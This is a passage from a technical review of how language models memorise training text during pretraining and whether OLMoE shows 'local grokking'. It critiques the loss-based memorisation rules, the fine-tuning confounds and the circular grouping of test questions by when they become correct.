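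Lesci and colleagues estimate it for groups of texts, using a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences:

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

The first bracket is the average improvement on texts from batch $g$ since just before the model trained on them. The second is the average improvement on held-out texts over the same steps. If the loss fell by 0.30 nats on the batch and by 0.20 on the held-out texts, the difference of 0.10 nats would count as memorisation. This estimate is valid if the two groups would have improved equally without training on the batch. The estimate is an average over the batch, so it cannot identify which texts the model stored.

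*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the ideal one. It used OLMo 2 1B, an openly released model with about a billion parameters, which the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and then trained on a further 50 billion. Banaei and colleagues re-ran this last stage in the original data order but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They could then compare their model with the institute's, which was trained without these documents. They also matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which one of each pair to include in training.

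Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure to a document raised its log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token relative to its partner. That makes a 50-token passage about three times as likely, for example raising its probability from $e^{-100}$ to about $e^{-98.9}$. The effect is real, as 85.4% of pairs came out in the expected order, but it is too small to notice on an ordinary loss curve. When Banaei and colleagues used loss alone to tell trained-on documents from held-out ones, they ranked a random trained-on document above a random held-out one only 51.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

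In the re-run, loss also fell by 0.0421 nats per token on research papers that neither model had trained on, apparently because the training data contained many similar papers. Loss on papers that were in the training data fell by only 0.0232 nats per token more than on their held-out partners. So when a model's loss on a mathematical text falls, most of the fall may come from training on other mathematical texts rather than from memorising that one.

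The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 nats per token at 32 copies, which roughly doubles the average probability of each token. After one exposure, however, even the ideal comparison rarely shows whether a particular document was in the training data. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents, it correctly flagged 3.8% of training documents.

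### Separating stored text from general knowledge

Morris and colleagues want a measure that applies to a single text and leaves out general knowledge. They divide the information in a trained model into *unintended memorisation*, which is information about a specific dataset, and *generalisation*, which is information about the process that generates such data. In terms of entropy $H$, with $\Theta$ for the true process and $\hat\Theta$ for the trained model, unintended memorisation is

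$$\text{mem}_U = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta).$$

Memorisation is how much the trained model reduces uncertainty about the data $X$ for someone who already knows the true process that generated $X$. Generalisation is the rest of the model's information about $X$.

To estimate this for one text, they use the link between prediction and compression: a model that gives a text probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A reference model $\theta$ stands in for general knowledge, and the estimate is

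$$\text{mem}_U(x) \approx \log_2 \max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\, p(x \mid \theta)\} - \log_2 p(x \mid \theta).$$

Unintended memorisation is above zero only if the trained model $\hat\theta$ predicts the text better than the reference model does. For example, if the loss on a 50-token passage is 1.8 nats per token under the trained model and 2.0 under the reference model, unintended memorisation is 10 nats, or about 14 bits.

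The weak point of this method is the reference model. In their experiments on text, Morris and colleagues used a reference that was trained on much more data than the small model and was sometimes larger. A small model may have memorised something about a text and still score zero because the reference is better at language. The reference was also trained on the small model's training texts, so anything the reference memorised about them lowers the estimate of what the small model memorised.

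A passage might have a loss of 2.00 nats per token in the trained model, 2.02 if the model had never trained on it, and 1.90 under a strong reference model. A lenient loss threshold would count the passage as memorised, but an extraction test almost certainly would not. Comparing the losses with and without training on the passage gives 0.02 nats per token, while unintended memorisation, measured against the reference model, is zero.

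### What happens when capacity fills

Morris and colleagues used their measure to estimate how much a model can memorise. They first made generalisation impossible by training on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried exactly $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits, and learning it didn't help a model predict any other string. The models were GPT-2-style transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained each model for a million steps in batches of 2,048 strings, and ran every combination of model and dataset size with five random seeds.

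As the dataset grew, total memorisation rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds, since training may not find the weights that store the most. With the largest datasets, up to 8 million strings, memorisation was still below the plateau when training stopped, although at this batch size each string would have appeared at least 250 times. Filling a model's capacity with patternless data evidently takes many passes.

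They then replaced the random strings with 64-token pieces of web text and removed the duplicates. With small training sets, the models memorised. Loss on held-out text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the training set exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, which leads to generalisation. They write that models memorise until their capacity fills, "at which point 'grokking' begins".

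The text experiments compare different models trained on datasets of different sizes, rather than following one model as it memorises, reaches capacity and then starts to generalise. The models that generalised had more data from the start. The paper does plot memorisation over training steps once, but for random strings, where there is nothing to generalise. Its discussion of limitations cites earlier work on double descent for the term "grokking". The result is therefore not evidence of grokking in the strict sense, and it doesn't show an abrupt rise in generalisation during training.

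Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps on one fixed dataset, so their dataset sizes are not equivalent to training times in a single pass. The amount of text processed in a single pass does grow with time, but a model halfway through has trained far less on each text than a model trained to saturation on half the data.

The capacity figure is more useful as a rough bound. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 25 gigabits, or some 3 gigabytes. Spread over 2 trillion training tokens, that is 0.013 bits per token. A model with good general knowledge and a loss of 2.0 nats per token would still need about 2.9 bits per token to reproduce the text exactly. The capacity is less than half a percent of that, so the model cannot memorise the whole training set.

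This is a long extrapolation, because a model with 7 billion parameters is 350 times the size of the largest model in the capacity experiments. It is even less reliable for a mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE. Each token passes through only a few of OLMoE's experts, whereas in the models that Morris and colleagues measured, it passes through nearly all the weights, so we can't assume that OLMoE stores the same amount per parameter. The conclusion would still hold if the true capacity were ten times higher, because the model could then store less than 5% of the necessary information.

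The bound doesn't prevent a model from memorising a particular text. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on far more data than it could memorise, and it could still reproduce one whole Japanese sequence from a single token. Most of the texts it had memorised best contained tokens that were very rare in its mainly English data.

### How memorisation rises, fades and returns

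Lesci and colleagues applied their estimator to Pythia checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. Memorisation of a batch was generally strongest right after the model trained on it, then declined and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing measurable. When the first pass ended at step 95,000, the most recent batches had left the strongest traces, and many batches had left no statistically detectable trace.

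A final checkpoint can conceal this forgetting. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the model remembered documents from early and late in the run about equally well at the end, but intermediate checkpoints showed that it had forgotten much more of the early ones. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps gained 0.0843 nats per token at their peak and kept at most 21% of that. Those inserted after step 20,000 gained only 0.0217, because the learning rate was by then much lower, but kept up to 82%, so both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018.

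Word-for-word extraction fluctuates much more. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tested about 1.2 million sequences on 112 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. At the final checkpoint, 2.19% were extractable. About 3.7% were extractable at one or more checkpoints, but only 0.09% at every checkpoint after the untrained one. Many sequences went in and out of being extractable 15 to 20 times.

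This makes it hard to say when the model memorised a sequence. We could choose the point when the sequence first became extractable, or the point after which it stayed extractable until the end of training. Both rules seem sensible, but their dates differ by most of the training run. Among sequences extractable at the end, half first became extractable within the first 6% of training, but more than half did not stay extractable until after 90% of training.

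Leybzon and Kervadec also found that the number of extractable sequences jumped at the final checkpoint, which they attributed to having kept only the sequences that were extractable at that checkpoint. When they selected at the 75% mark instead, the jump moved there. About 19% of the selected sequences had not been extractable one checkpoint earlier, and 18% were no longer extractable one checkpoint later.

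Some texts become extractable long after the model last processed them. Biderman and colleagues examined sequences from the first part of training that Pythia-12B could reproduce at the end, and found that only half were extractable at the first checkpoint they tested. Duan and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, using complex texts that each model had apparently processed just once. Between checkpoints, the generated text moved closer to the original about as often as it moved away, with no overall trend. Some continuations needed more than 50 edits to match the original at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, though the researchers found no new exposure to the text.

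To test whether such texts had been in the weights all along, Duan and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights of the step-10,000 checkpoint 200 times and kept the best result for each text. This recovered many of the apparently forgotten texts but failed on texts the model had not yet processed. The recoverable texts also had a clearly lower loss than the others, so here measuring loss could detect stored texts that extraction had missed.

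That is good evidence that a model can store a text that is not extractable. It is less certain that the model saw no similar text again later in training. The filter removed texts that shared an exact 30-token sequence with another, but two of the published examples are an automated chat message and a blog disclaimer, which tend to recur with small changes.

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* examines a larger model, OLMo-2 13B. Memorisation increased with repetition, and text from the final "cooldown" phase became much easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model had seen it fewer times in total. The study also compared single models with merged ones, which average the weights of several models. The merged models' losses suggested less overfitting, yet training text was often easier to extract from them than from any of their component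 models.

According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), models memorise new sequences most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. One possible reason is that a model very early in training has learned too little about language to encode a passage.

Eichin and colleagues' results fit that suggestion. In Pythia-1B, the loss on sequences the model would eventually memorise separated from the loss on comparison sequences within the first 1,000 steps. Scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, first levelled off around step 10,000. Much of the memorisation had happened by then, so it came before or alongside basic grammar. This doesn't resemble the long, flat delay in the arithmetic experiments, but models learn grammar early and could learn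 a harder skill much later.

### Whether memorisation is ever complete

The capacity bound rules out memorising an entire pretraining corpus. It is also hard to tell when a model has finished memorising a single text, because the text can become extractable, stop being extractable, and later become extractable again. Repeating the data doesn't necessarily make memorisation more orderly. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) followed models over several passes through the data and found that the models neither accumulated memorised sequences steadily nor simply favoured recent ones.

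The average loss on a group of texts can settle, which is why it is attractive as a memorisation curve. But the loss at step $c$ combines two quantities:

$$\ell_c(x) = \ell_c^{\text{without}}(x) - \tau_{x,c},$$

where $\ell_c^{\text{without}}$ is the loss that the model would have had without training on the text, and $\tau_{x,c}$ is now the gain per token from having done so. Suppose that $\tau$ fades from 0.08 to 0.02 nats while general learning lowers $\ell^{\text{without}}$ by 0.06. The measured loss stays flat. It looks as if memorisation has finished, when in fact the model is forgetting the text and getting better at others like it.

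Loss also tends to settle near the end of any run whose learning rate shrinks towards zero, because the weights barely change. A rule that compares each text's loss with its final value therefore depends partly on when the developers stopped training and how they lowered the learning rate.

A researcher can still pick a threshold and apply it consistently, but the measured lag between memorisation and a later benchmark gain will depend on that choice. In Pythia-1B, much of the token-level memorisation happened before step 20,000, but the share of sequences that could be extracted in full did not reach about half until roughly step 70,000. A benchmark gain at step 50,000 would therefore come long after memorisation by the token-level measure, but before much of it by the full-extraction measure.

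## Memorisation and benchmark scores across the OLMoE checkpoints

The strongest evidence that a full-size language model groks comes from OLMoE's training run. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, the conference version of their work on local grokking, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) tracked the loss on thousands of individual texts through that run and compared it with the model's success on benchmark questions. The model began to answer mathematics questions reliably between 120,000 and 485,000 steps after its loss on related texts settled. The closest earlier study they cite used a model with 162 million parameters and looked only at copying.

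### The model, the texts and the tests

OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters and uses about 1.3 billion of them for each token. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) report training the model on 5.1 trillion tokens, about 1.3 passes over a corpus of 4.06 trillion tokens. They shuffled the corpus before each pass and released a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. Each step processed 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so the first pass ended around step 968,000.

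Li and colleagues took ten of these checkpoints: step 5,000, step 125,000, and then one about every 120,000 steps up to step 1,100,000. They studied four domains, with 10,000 training texts for each:

| Domain | Training texts | Benchmark | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OpenWebMath (web pages) | DART-Math problems | MetaMathQA |
| Code | StarCoder data | HumanEval+ | CodeAlpaca |
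| Commonsense | books from the Dolma collection | CommonsenseQA | Alpaca |
| Domain-specific | wiki text matching "Organic Chemistry" | college chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Alpaca |

They also report 10,000 test items per domain, but there are not that many distinct code problems. HumanEval, which HumanEval+ extends with stricter tests, has only 164 (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Benchmarks*), so a single problem moves the code score by about 0.6 percentage points.

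The memorisation rule uses only the loss. A text $i$ counts as memorised from the first checkpoint $t$ for which

$$\ell_i(\theta_s) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell_i(\theta_s) - \ell_i(\theta_T)| \le \delta \quad\text{at every checkpoint } s \ge t,$$

where $\ell_i(\theta_s)$ is the average loss per token on the text at checkpoint $s$, and $\theta_T$ is the model at the last checkpoint. The first condition requires the loss to be low, and the second requires it to have stopped changing. The tolerance $\delta$ is 0.05 nats in every domain, while the threshold $\varepsilon$ differs between domains.

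Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may fail a question because it does not answer in the expected form. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE did not learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter until around 1 trillion tokens, or about step 240,000. A late rise in scores on a test in that format may therefore come from learning the format, even if the model's knowledge of the subject has been improving all along.

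The fine-tuning method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights as they are and learns a small correction to some of them. Up to a scaling factor, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA.$$

In OLMoE, $W$ is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, with about 4.2 million entries. With a rank of 32, $B$ is 2,048 × 32 and $A$ is 32 × 2,048, so the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers. Li and colleagues corrected three matrices in each of the 16 layers, all in the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. This adds about 6.3 million adjustable numbers, less than 0.1% of the model's size. They fine-tuned each checkpoint for three passes over the data listed in the table.

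They also tried to exclude test items that the model had seen in pretraining. They used Min-K%++, a method that looks at the probabilities a model gives to a text's least expected tokens to guess whether the text was in its training data. They removed the 10% of items with the highest scores. They chose 10% as a precaution because they couldn't reliably estimate how many items the model had seen. Some seen items may well remain, since a single exposure left only a faint trace in Banaei and colleagues' experiment.

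### A late gain with a flat loss

In each domain, the number of memorised texts grew steadily over the checkpoints. Benchmark performance was unstable early in training and improved steadily only after the model had memorised a substantial number of texts. In mathematics and code, the model had memorised many more texts by that point than in the other two domains.

Li and colleagues say that this differs from the original phenomenon, which they call "global grokking", in more than scale. In global grokking, a network memorises most of its training data at about the same time and later improves on most test examples together. They conclude that this "cannot be found in LLM pretraining", because the model memorises different texts at very different times.

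Li and colleagues therefore looked for the effect within each domain. They grouped the training texts by when the model had memorised them, grouped the test questions by when it began to answer them consistently, and paired groups with similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they show, the texts were memorised by steps 5,000, 125,000, 245,000 and 370,000, and the model mastered the paired questions 120,000, 365,000, 370,000 and 485,000 steps later, respectively. The lag was longer for texts memorised later. They interpret this as an effect of difficulty, with harder material taking longer to memorise and then longer to generalise from.

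Repeated training data is unlikely to explain these gains, because all four lags ended before the model had finished its first pass through the data. The overall training loss would not have revealed the gains. After mathematics accuracy began its sustained rise, its correlation with training loss was −0.04, although this is based on fewer than ten checkpoints. Li and colleagues also report that the model kept changing which experts it used for the memorised texts after the loss had settled, which would be consistent with it still reorganising what it had learned.

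OLMoE therefore probably got better at mathematics questions while its loss on some related texts stayed flat. It is less clear whether the flat loss indicates memorisation, and whether the later gain came from anything other than further training.

### Which texts count as memorised

The number of texts counted as memorised is largely a design choice. Li and colleagues tried values of $\varepsilon$ in steps of 0.1 and chose one for each domain that let 20–25% of the texts qualify before the last checkpoint. This gave them enough texts to study, but at least three quarters of the texts in every domain did not qualify in time. The choice also affects the comparison between domains, because a stricter threshold for mathematics would have reduced the number of texts counted as memorised when the mathematics benchmark score began to rise.

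Li and colleagues tested other thresholds only in the chemistry domain. They varied $\varepsilon$ from 1.5 to 2.0 with $\delta$ fixed at 0.05, and then $\delta$ from 0.03 to 0.05 with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 2.0. The trend in expert routing after memorisation hardly changed, but they did not recompute the lags. They write that $\varepsilon$ "only shifts the point where samples are considered memorized". But each lag is counted from that point, so shifting it changes the length of the lag. An $\varepsilon$ of 2.0 is also lenient, since a model can reach a loss close to 2.0 on text it has never processed.

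The tolerance $\delta$ makes the date of memorisation depend on when training ends. Suppose a text's loss is 1.47 at step 370,000, 1.45 at step 490,000, 1.43 at step 735,000 and 1.41 at the last checkpoint. The text counts as memorised from step 490,000, because its loss at step 370,000 was 0.06 above the final value. If training had stopped at step 735,000, the text would have counted as memorised from step 370,000 and its lag would have been 120,000 steps longer, even though the model at step 370,000 would have been the same.

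The rule also guarantees the plateau in each group's loss, because it selects texts on which the model had stopped improving. A text whose loss kept falling by more than 0.05 nats could not belong to an early group, however closely related to the test questions. The plateau is therefore not evidence that the model had stopped learning mathematics from its training data.

#### Texts the model had not yet processed

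By step 5,000, OLMoE had processed about 21 billion tokens, or 0.5% of its corpus. If the mathematical texts are a random sample of that corpus, the model had not yet trained on about 99.5% of the texts it had supposedly memorised by then. At step 370,000, it had processed 38% of the corpus, so well over half of the texts in the fourth group were probably still new to it. Copies elsewhere on the web would somewhat reduce these shares of unseen texts.

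A single exposure would also be hard to detect with this rule. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training once on a document lowered its loss by about 0.02 nats per token, less than half of $\delta$. For most texts, the rule cannot distinguish a model that has trained on the text from one that has not.

Li and colleagues accept that a text can qualify as memorised before the model has processed it, but they distinguish this from generalisation in their sense, which is success on new tasks. The distinction is fair, because predicting the next word of a web page about algebra is easier than solving an algebra problem. But a lag between the two would then separate generalisation to new text from generalisation to new tasks, rather than memorisation from generalisation.

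The commonsense domain appears to be a real case of this problem. Its training texts are books from the Dolma collection, but the corpus that Muennighoff and colleagues describe consists of web pages, code, scientific papers, mathematical material, Wikipedia and Wikibooks. They list no collection of ordinary books, and they use Dolma's books to measure OLMoE's loss on text from outside its training set. Unless the same books also appeared on web pages in the corpus, the model never trained on them. Li and colleagues nonetheless set the threshold so that at least a fifth of these texts counted as memorised.

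As a control, researchers could apply the same rule to mathematical pages that the developers left out of the corpus and check whether as many qualify at the same steps. If they did, the rule would be measuring how predictable the texts are. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, similarly criticise Li and colleagues for defining grokking using training loss alone, with no validation split. Li and colleagues do use separate validation texts, but only to calculate how well validation loss tracks benchmark accuracy.

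### What fine-tuning adds

Muckatira and colleagues also object to the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested each checkpoint only after further training, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern they report.

Fine-tuning can greatly change OLMoE's scores. Muennighoff and colleagues instruction-tuned the finished model on about 600,000 examples. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 3.0% to 40.5%, and its score on HumanEval rose from 22.4% to 51.6%. They attribute the GSM8K gain mainly to the mathematical data in the tuning set, since the pretraining corpus contained relatively little mathematics. The tuning set included MetaMathQA, the dataset that Li and colleagues used for their mathematics domain. The LoRA corrections are far smaller than this instruction tuning, so they probably added less to the scores, but Li and colleagues do not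 report how much.

Ying and colleagues scored nearly the same checkpoints without any fine-tuning, giving the model one worked example in each prompt for the benchmarks below. I have put some of their results side by side:

| Step | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 25.7 | 27.2 |
| 245,000 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 33.6 | 32.2 |
| 365,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 42.2 | 41.3 |
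| 490,000 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 47.7 | 42.1 |
| 735,000 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| 975,000 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 57.6 | 47.5 |
| 1,200,000 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 60.5 | 50.1 |

On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the score rose by 1.6 percentage points over the whole period, and never by more than 0.6 points between consecutive checkpoints. The score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, improved quickly at first and then more slowly. The largest jump on MMLU, 9 points, came just after the model reached 1 trillion tokens, the point at which it began to handle multiple-choice questions.

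This doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who used different mathematics problems and removed some of them. A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes on individual questions, as the smooth overall loss in Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment hid abrupt drops on individual tokens. But the ordinary scores don't independently support a late jump in mathematics performance. If there was one, fine-tuning either was needed to reveal it or helped create it.

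Li and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same fine-tuning, so a consistent difference between an early checkpoint and a late one must come from the pretraining in between. The later checkpoint may already have been able to solve the problems and needed only to learn the answer format, or it may have learned problem-solving from MetaMathQA more quickly. Faster learning would be a real benefit of longer pretraining, but it would not show that the pretrained model had suddenly generalised from mathematical texts it had memorised.

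Li and colleagues' own check on fine-tuning was limited. They doubled the LoRA rank from 32 to 64 in the commonsense domain and found that the correlations between expert routing and benchmark accuracy barely changed. They did not repeat the check in mathematics, re-measure any lag, or compare the results with an untuned model. They also tested a second mixture-of-experts model without fine-tuning, which had 55 million parameters and which they trained on about 25 billion tokens. Routing again correlated strongly with accuracy on commonsense benchmarks, but they did not report any lags between memorised texts and matched questions. Scoring the same questions at the same ten checkpoints with and without the LoRA corrections would directly address Muckatira and colleagues' objection.

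### The lags and the strict definition

The lags are imprecise because the checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart. Texts that had settled by step 125,000 may have settled at any time after step 5,000. Similarly, if the model answered a question reliably from step 490,000, it may have become able to do so at any time after step 370,000. The fourth column of the table below gives the possible range for each true lag, and the last column gives the amount of text the model processed during the reported lag.

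| Texts settled by step | Questions mastered by step | Reported lag (steps) | Possible lag (steps) | Text processed during the lag (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | up to 125,000 | 0.5 trillion |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 245,000–485,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 245,000–490,000 | 1.6 trillion |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 365,000–610,000 | 2.0 trillion |

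The shortest lag is one checkpoint interval, so the real delay for the first group could be close to zero. The second and third lags are both three intervals, and the 5,000-step difference between them is not meaningful. The claim that later memorisation brings a longer lag is therefore based on a sequence of one, three, three and four intervals. The pattern also could not continue for the rest of the run, because a text memorised at step 735,000 could have a lag of at most 365,000 steps before the last checkpoint.

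The strict definition measures the lag relative to the settling time, and on that measure the trend reverses. The reported lags are 24, 2.9, 1.5 and 1.3 times as long as the settling times. The first two ratios are very uncertain because the texts may have settled much earlier than the checkpoints show. For the last two groups, the checkpoints limit the ratio to between about one and four. These ratios are far smaller than the thousandfold delay in Power and colleagues' division run, but are comparable to the shorter delays in some other small networks.

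The checkpoints also cannot show how abrupt the gains were. A score that appears to jump between two checkpoints may have risen gradually over the 120,000 steps and half a trillion tokens between them. Sorting questions by when the model mastered them can make a group's curve steeper than the underlying change.

The clearest difference from strict grokking is that OLMoE kept training on new data. OpenWebMath, the source of the mathematical training texts, made up about 0.3% of the shuffled corpus. OLMoE would therefore have processed roughly 1.6 billion new tokens from it during the shortest lag and 6.4 billion during the longest, plus mathematics from other sources. Learning from this new text alone could explain the late gains.

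The OLMoE results do little better on the other two conditions. The settled loss on the selected texts does not show that the model had fitted them, especially since it had not yet processed most of them. The benchmark questions were also not held-out examples of the training task. Of the five conditions, the results come closest to meeting the one about delay, and only if a lag of one to four times the settling time is long enough.

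Li and colleagues do not claim to meet all five. By their own definition, local grokking did occur, because performance on the matched questions rose well after the loss on the matched texts had levelled off. For the later groups, the gap is too wide for the spacing of the checkpoints to explain. Their measurements do not show whether OLMoE reorganised knowledge it already had or went on learning in the ordinary way, with some skills taking more text than others.

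## How sorting test questions by outcome can create a leap

Li and colleagues sorted questions by when OLMoE began to answer them reliably, and found late jumps in accuracy within the resulting groups. Sorting this way would produce the sudden rise at step 855,000 in one group even if the model's ability had been growing gradually, so the rise doesn't show that ability jumped at that step.

### A jump that the rule guarantees

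Li and colleagues assign each question to the earliest step from which its answers stay correct, with a mean accuracy above 0.8 and at most one later error. Suppose that question $j$ gets one score per checkpoint, $y_j(s)$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose also that the starting checkpoint must itself be right, and that the mean runs from there to the last checkpoint, $T$. The question then joins the group for checkpoint

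$$q_j = \min\Big\{t : y_j(t)=1,\;\; \sum_{s>t}\big[1-y_j(s)\big]\le 1,\;\; \frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{s\ge t} y_j(s) > 0.8\Big\}.$$

The model must have answered the question incorrectly at the checkpoint just before $q_j$. If it had answered correctly there too, the number of later errors would be the same and the mean would be no lower, so the question would have qualified one checkpoint earlier. This applies to every question in the group, so the group's accuracy is exactly 0% at the checkpoint before $q$ and exactly 100% at $q$. The only exception is a group that qualifies at the first checkpoint.

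The rule also largely determines the scores after $q$. A question can have a later error only if at least six checkpoints remain, counting $q$ itself, because one error in five scores gives a mean of exactly 0.8 and the rule requires a mean above 0.8. With ten checkpoints, only the groups for step 490,000 and earlier have that many left, so every group from step 615,000 onwards must score 100% at all its remaining checkpoints. In *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, an earlier version of the study, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) describe accuracy "abruptly rising to perfect generalization", but the sorting rule guarantees perfect accuracy in these later groups.

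The rule is looser further back and allows occasional early successes. A question with the history 0100111111 joins the group for the fifth checkpoint, step 490,000. Its success at the second checkpoint doesn't count because two errors follow. The histories 1000111111, 0010110111 and 0000111111 join the same group. Average accuracy over these four questions is 25% at each of the first three checkpoints, dips to 0 at the fourth and leaps to 100% at the fifth, although each early success was a single isolated answer.

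One wrong answer can also make a question's date much later. A question with the history 0000011111 qualifies at step 615,000. If the model also gets it wrong at step 980,000, the history becomes 0000011101 and the question doesn't qualify until step 1,100,000. That delay of 485,000 steps is as long as the longest lag that Li and colleagues report.

### Sorting questions that all improve smoothly

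The effect is easiest to see in a made-up set of equally hard questions, where the model at checkpoint $t$ answers each one correctly with probability $t/10$, independently of its other answers. Overall accuracy rises in a straight line from 10% to 100%, and no question's chance of success jumps. Applying the rule to this set gives the following expected accuracies for two of the groups.

| Step | All questions (%) | Group for step 615,000 (%) | Group for step 855,000 (%) |
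|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 125,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 245,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 370,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 490,000 | 50 | 0 | 29 |
| 615,000 | 60 | 100 | 43 |
| 735,000 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| 855,000 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 980,000 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first of these groups has two zeros because a question answered correctly at step 370,000 would have qualified there, with step 490,000 as its one permitted error. The two groups contain about 9% and 15% of the questions, so a larger test set would not remove the false leap and would only make it look cleaner.

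In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019), Makin and Orban de Xivry call this kind of mistake circular analysis. They give the example of researchers who split neurons by their activity before an intervention. The less active neurons then appear to speed up in response, and the more active ones to slow down. The same pattern could appear in pure noise, because an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The authors say selecting data is harmless if the selection is statistically independent of the result when there is no real effect. Grouping questions by when they become correct, and then plotting when they become correct, does not meet that condition.

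Unlike the made-up questions, real ones vary widely in difficulty, and a model that answers one correctly at one checkpoint is more likely to do so at the next. Both differences reduce the number of lucky early successes, but the step from 0 to 100% remains. It can occur even without luck. If a model always gives its most probable answer, its score on a question jumps as soon as the right answer becomes the most probable, even if the probabilities have been changing slowly.

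### When a leap is real

Psychologists have dealt with almost the same problem. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, examined backward learning curves, which line up learners at the moment when they reach a set standard. The standard was at least 83% correct in a block of six trials, sustained afterwards. They applied this method to ALCOVE, a model of category learning that adjusts its weights gradually. ALCOVE's accuracy appeared to dip and then leap as it reached the standard, because if the block before had met the standard, it would have counted as part of the successful run. When Smith and Ell froze the model's weights as they were before the apparent leap and tested it on 100 more blocks, its accuracy was already above 90%.

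The result was different for people, whose accuracy went from about 55% to about 96% within one block when they learned to sort patterns by a simple rule. Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of ability before and after reaching the standard, 10,000 times each, and found that hardly any of this leap came from the alignment method. Someone who is right 55% of the time seldom scores 83% on a block by luck, so excluding such blocks changes little.

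The size of the artefact therefore depends on how able the learner was before the leap and how easily it could pass each measurement by luck. This is easy with OLMoE's questions, since a learner with a 55% chance on each trial gets any single question right 55% of the time, but reaches the standard in about 16% of six-trial blocks.

On the other hand, the model may have had very little ability on the later mathematics questions until late in training. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues say that accuracy stayed near chance for a long time before each rise. The rule forces a zero only at the last one or two checkpoints before most of these jumps, so a longer flat stretch would be evidence that the questions had been hard for the model. It would not show how fast the ability then grew. The group that qualified at step 125,000 can't be checked for such a stretch, because its only earlier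 checkpoint is the one that must be zero.

### Lags between matched groups

A separate problem is that the reported lags depend on which texts Li and colleagues paired with which questions. They used a small language model to turn each text and question into a list of numbers, then calculated the average similarity between each text group and each question group. The Hungarian algorithm then found the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. A group may not be matched with its most similar partner, because pairing that partner with another group can give a higher total.

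Li and colleagues concentrated on the text groups that the model had memorised earliest, because these leave more checkpoints to study afterwards. That reason is sensible, but the choice also favours positive lags, because a text group dated to the first checkpoint cannot be paired with questions that the model mastered earlier.

Suppose that there are nine text groups and nine question groups, dated to the same nine checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 980,000, and that every possible matching is equally likely. The four earliest text groups can then receive partners in $9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 = 3{,}024$ ways. To count the ways in which all four lags are positive, start with the fourth text group. It needs one of the five later question groups. The third text group can choose from six later question groups, of which one has gone, so it also has five options. The second has seven minus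 two and the first has eight minus three:

$$\frac{5^4}{9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6} = \frac{625}{3{,}024} \approx 21\%.$$

Li and colleagues do not report the number of question groups. If there were a tenth group, for the last checkpoint, the chance of random matching producing four positive lags out of four would be $6^4/5{,}040$, or about 26%. Four positive lags are therefore weak evidence that memorisation comes first. The size of the lags adds little, because random matching among nine groups would give the four earliest an average lag of about 305,000 steps, compared with the reported 335,000.

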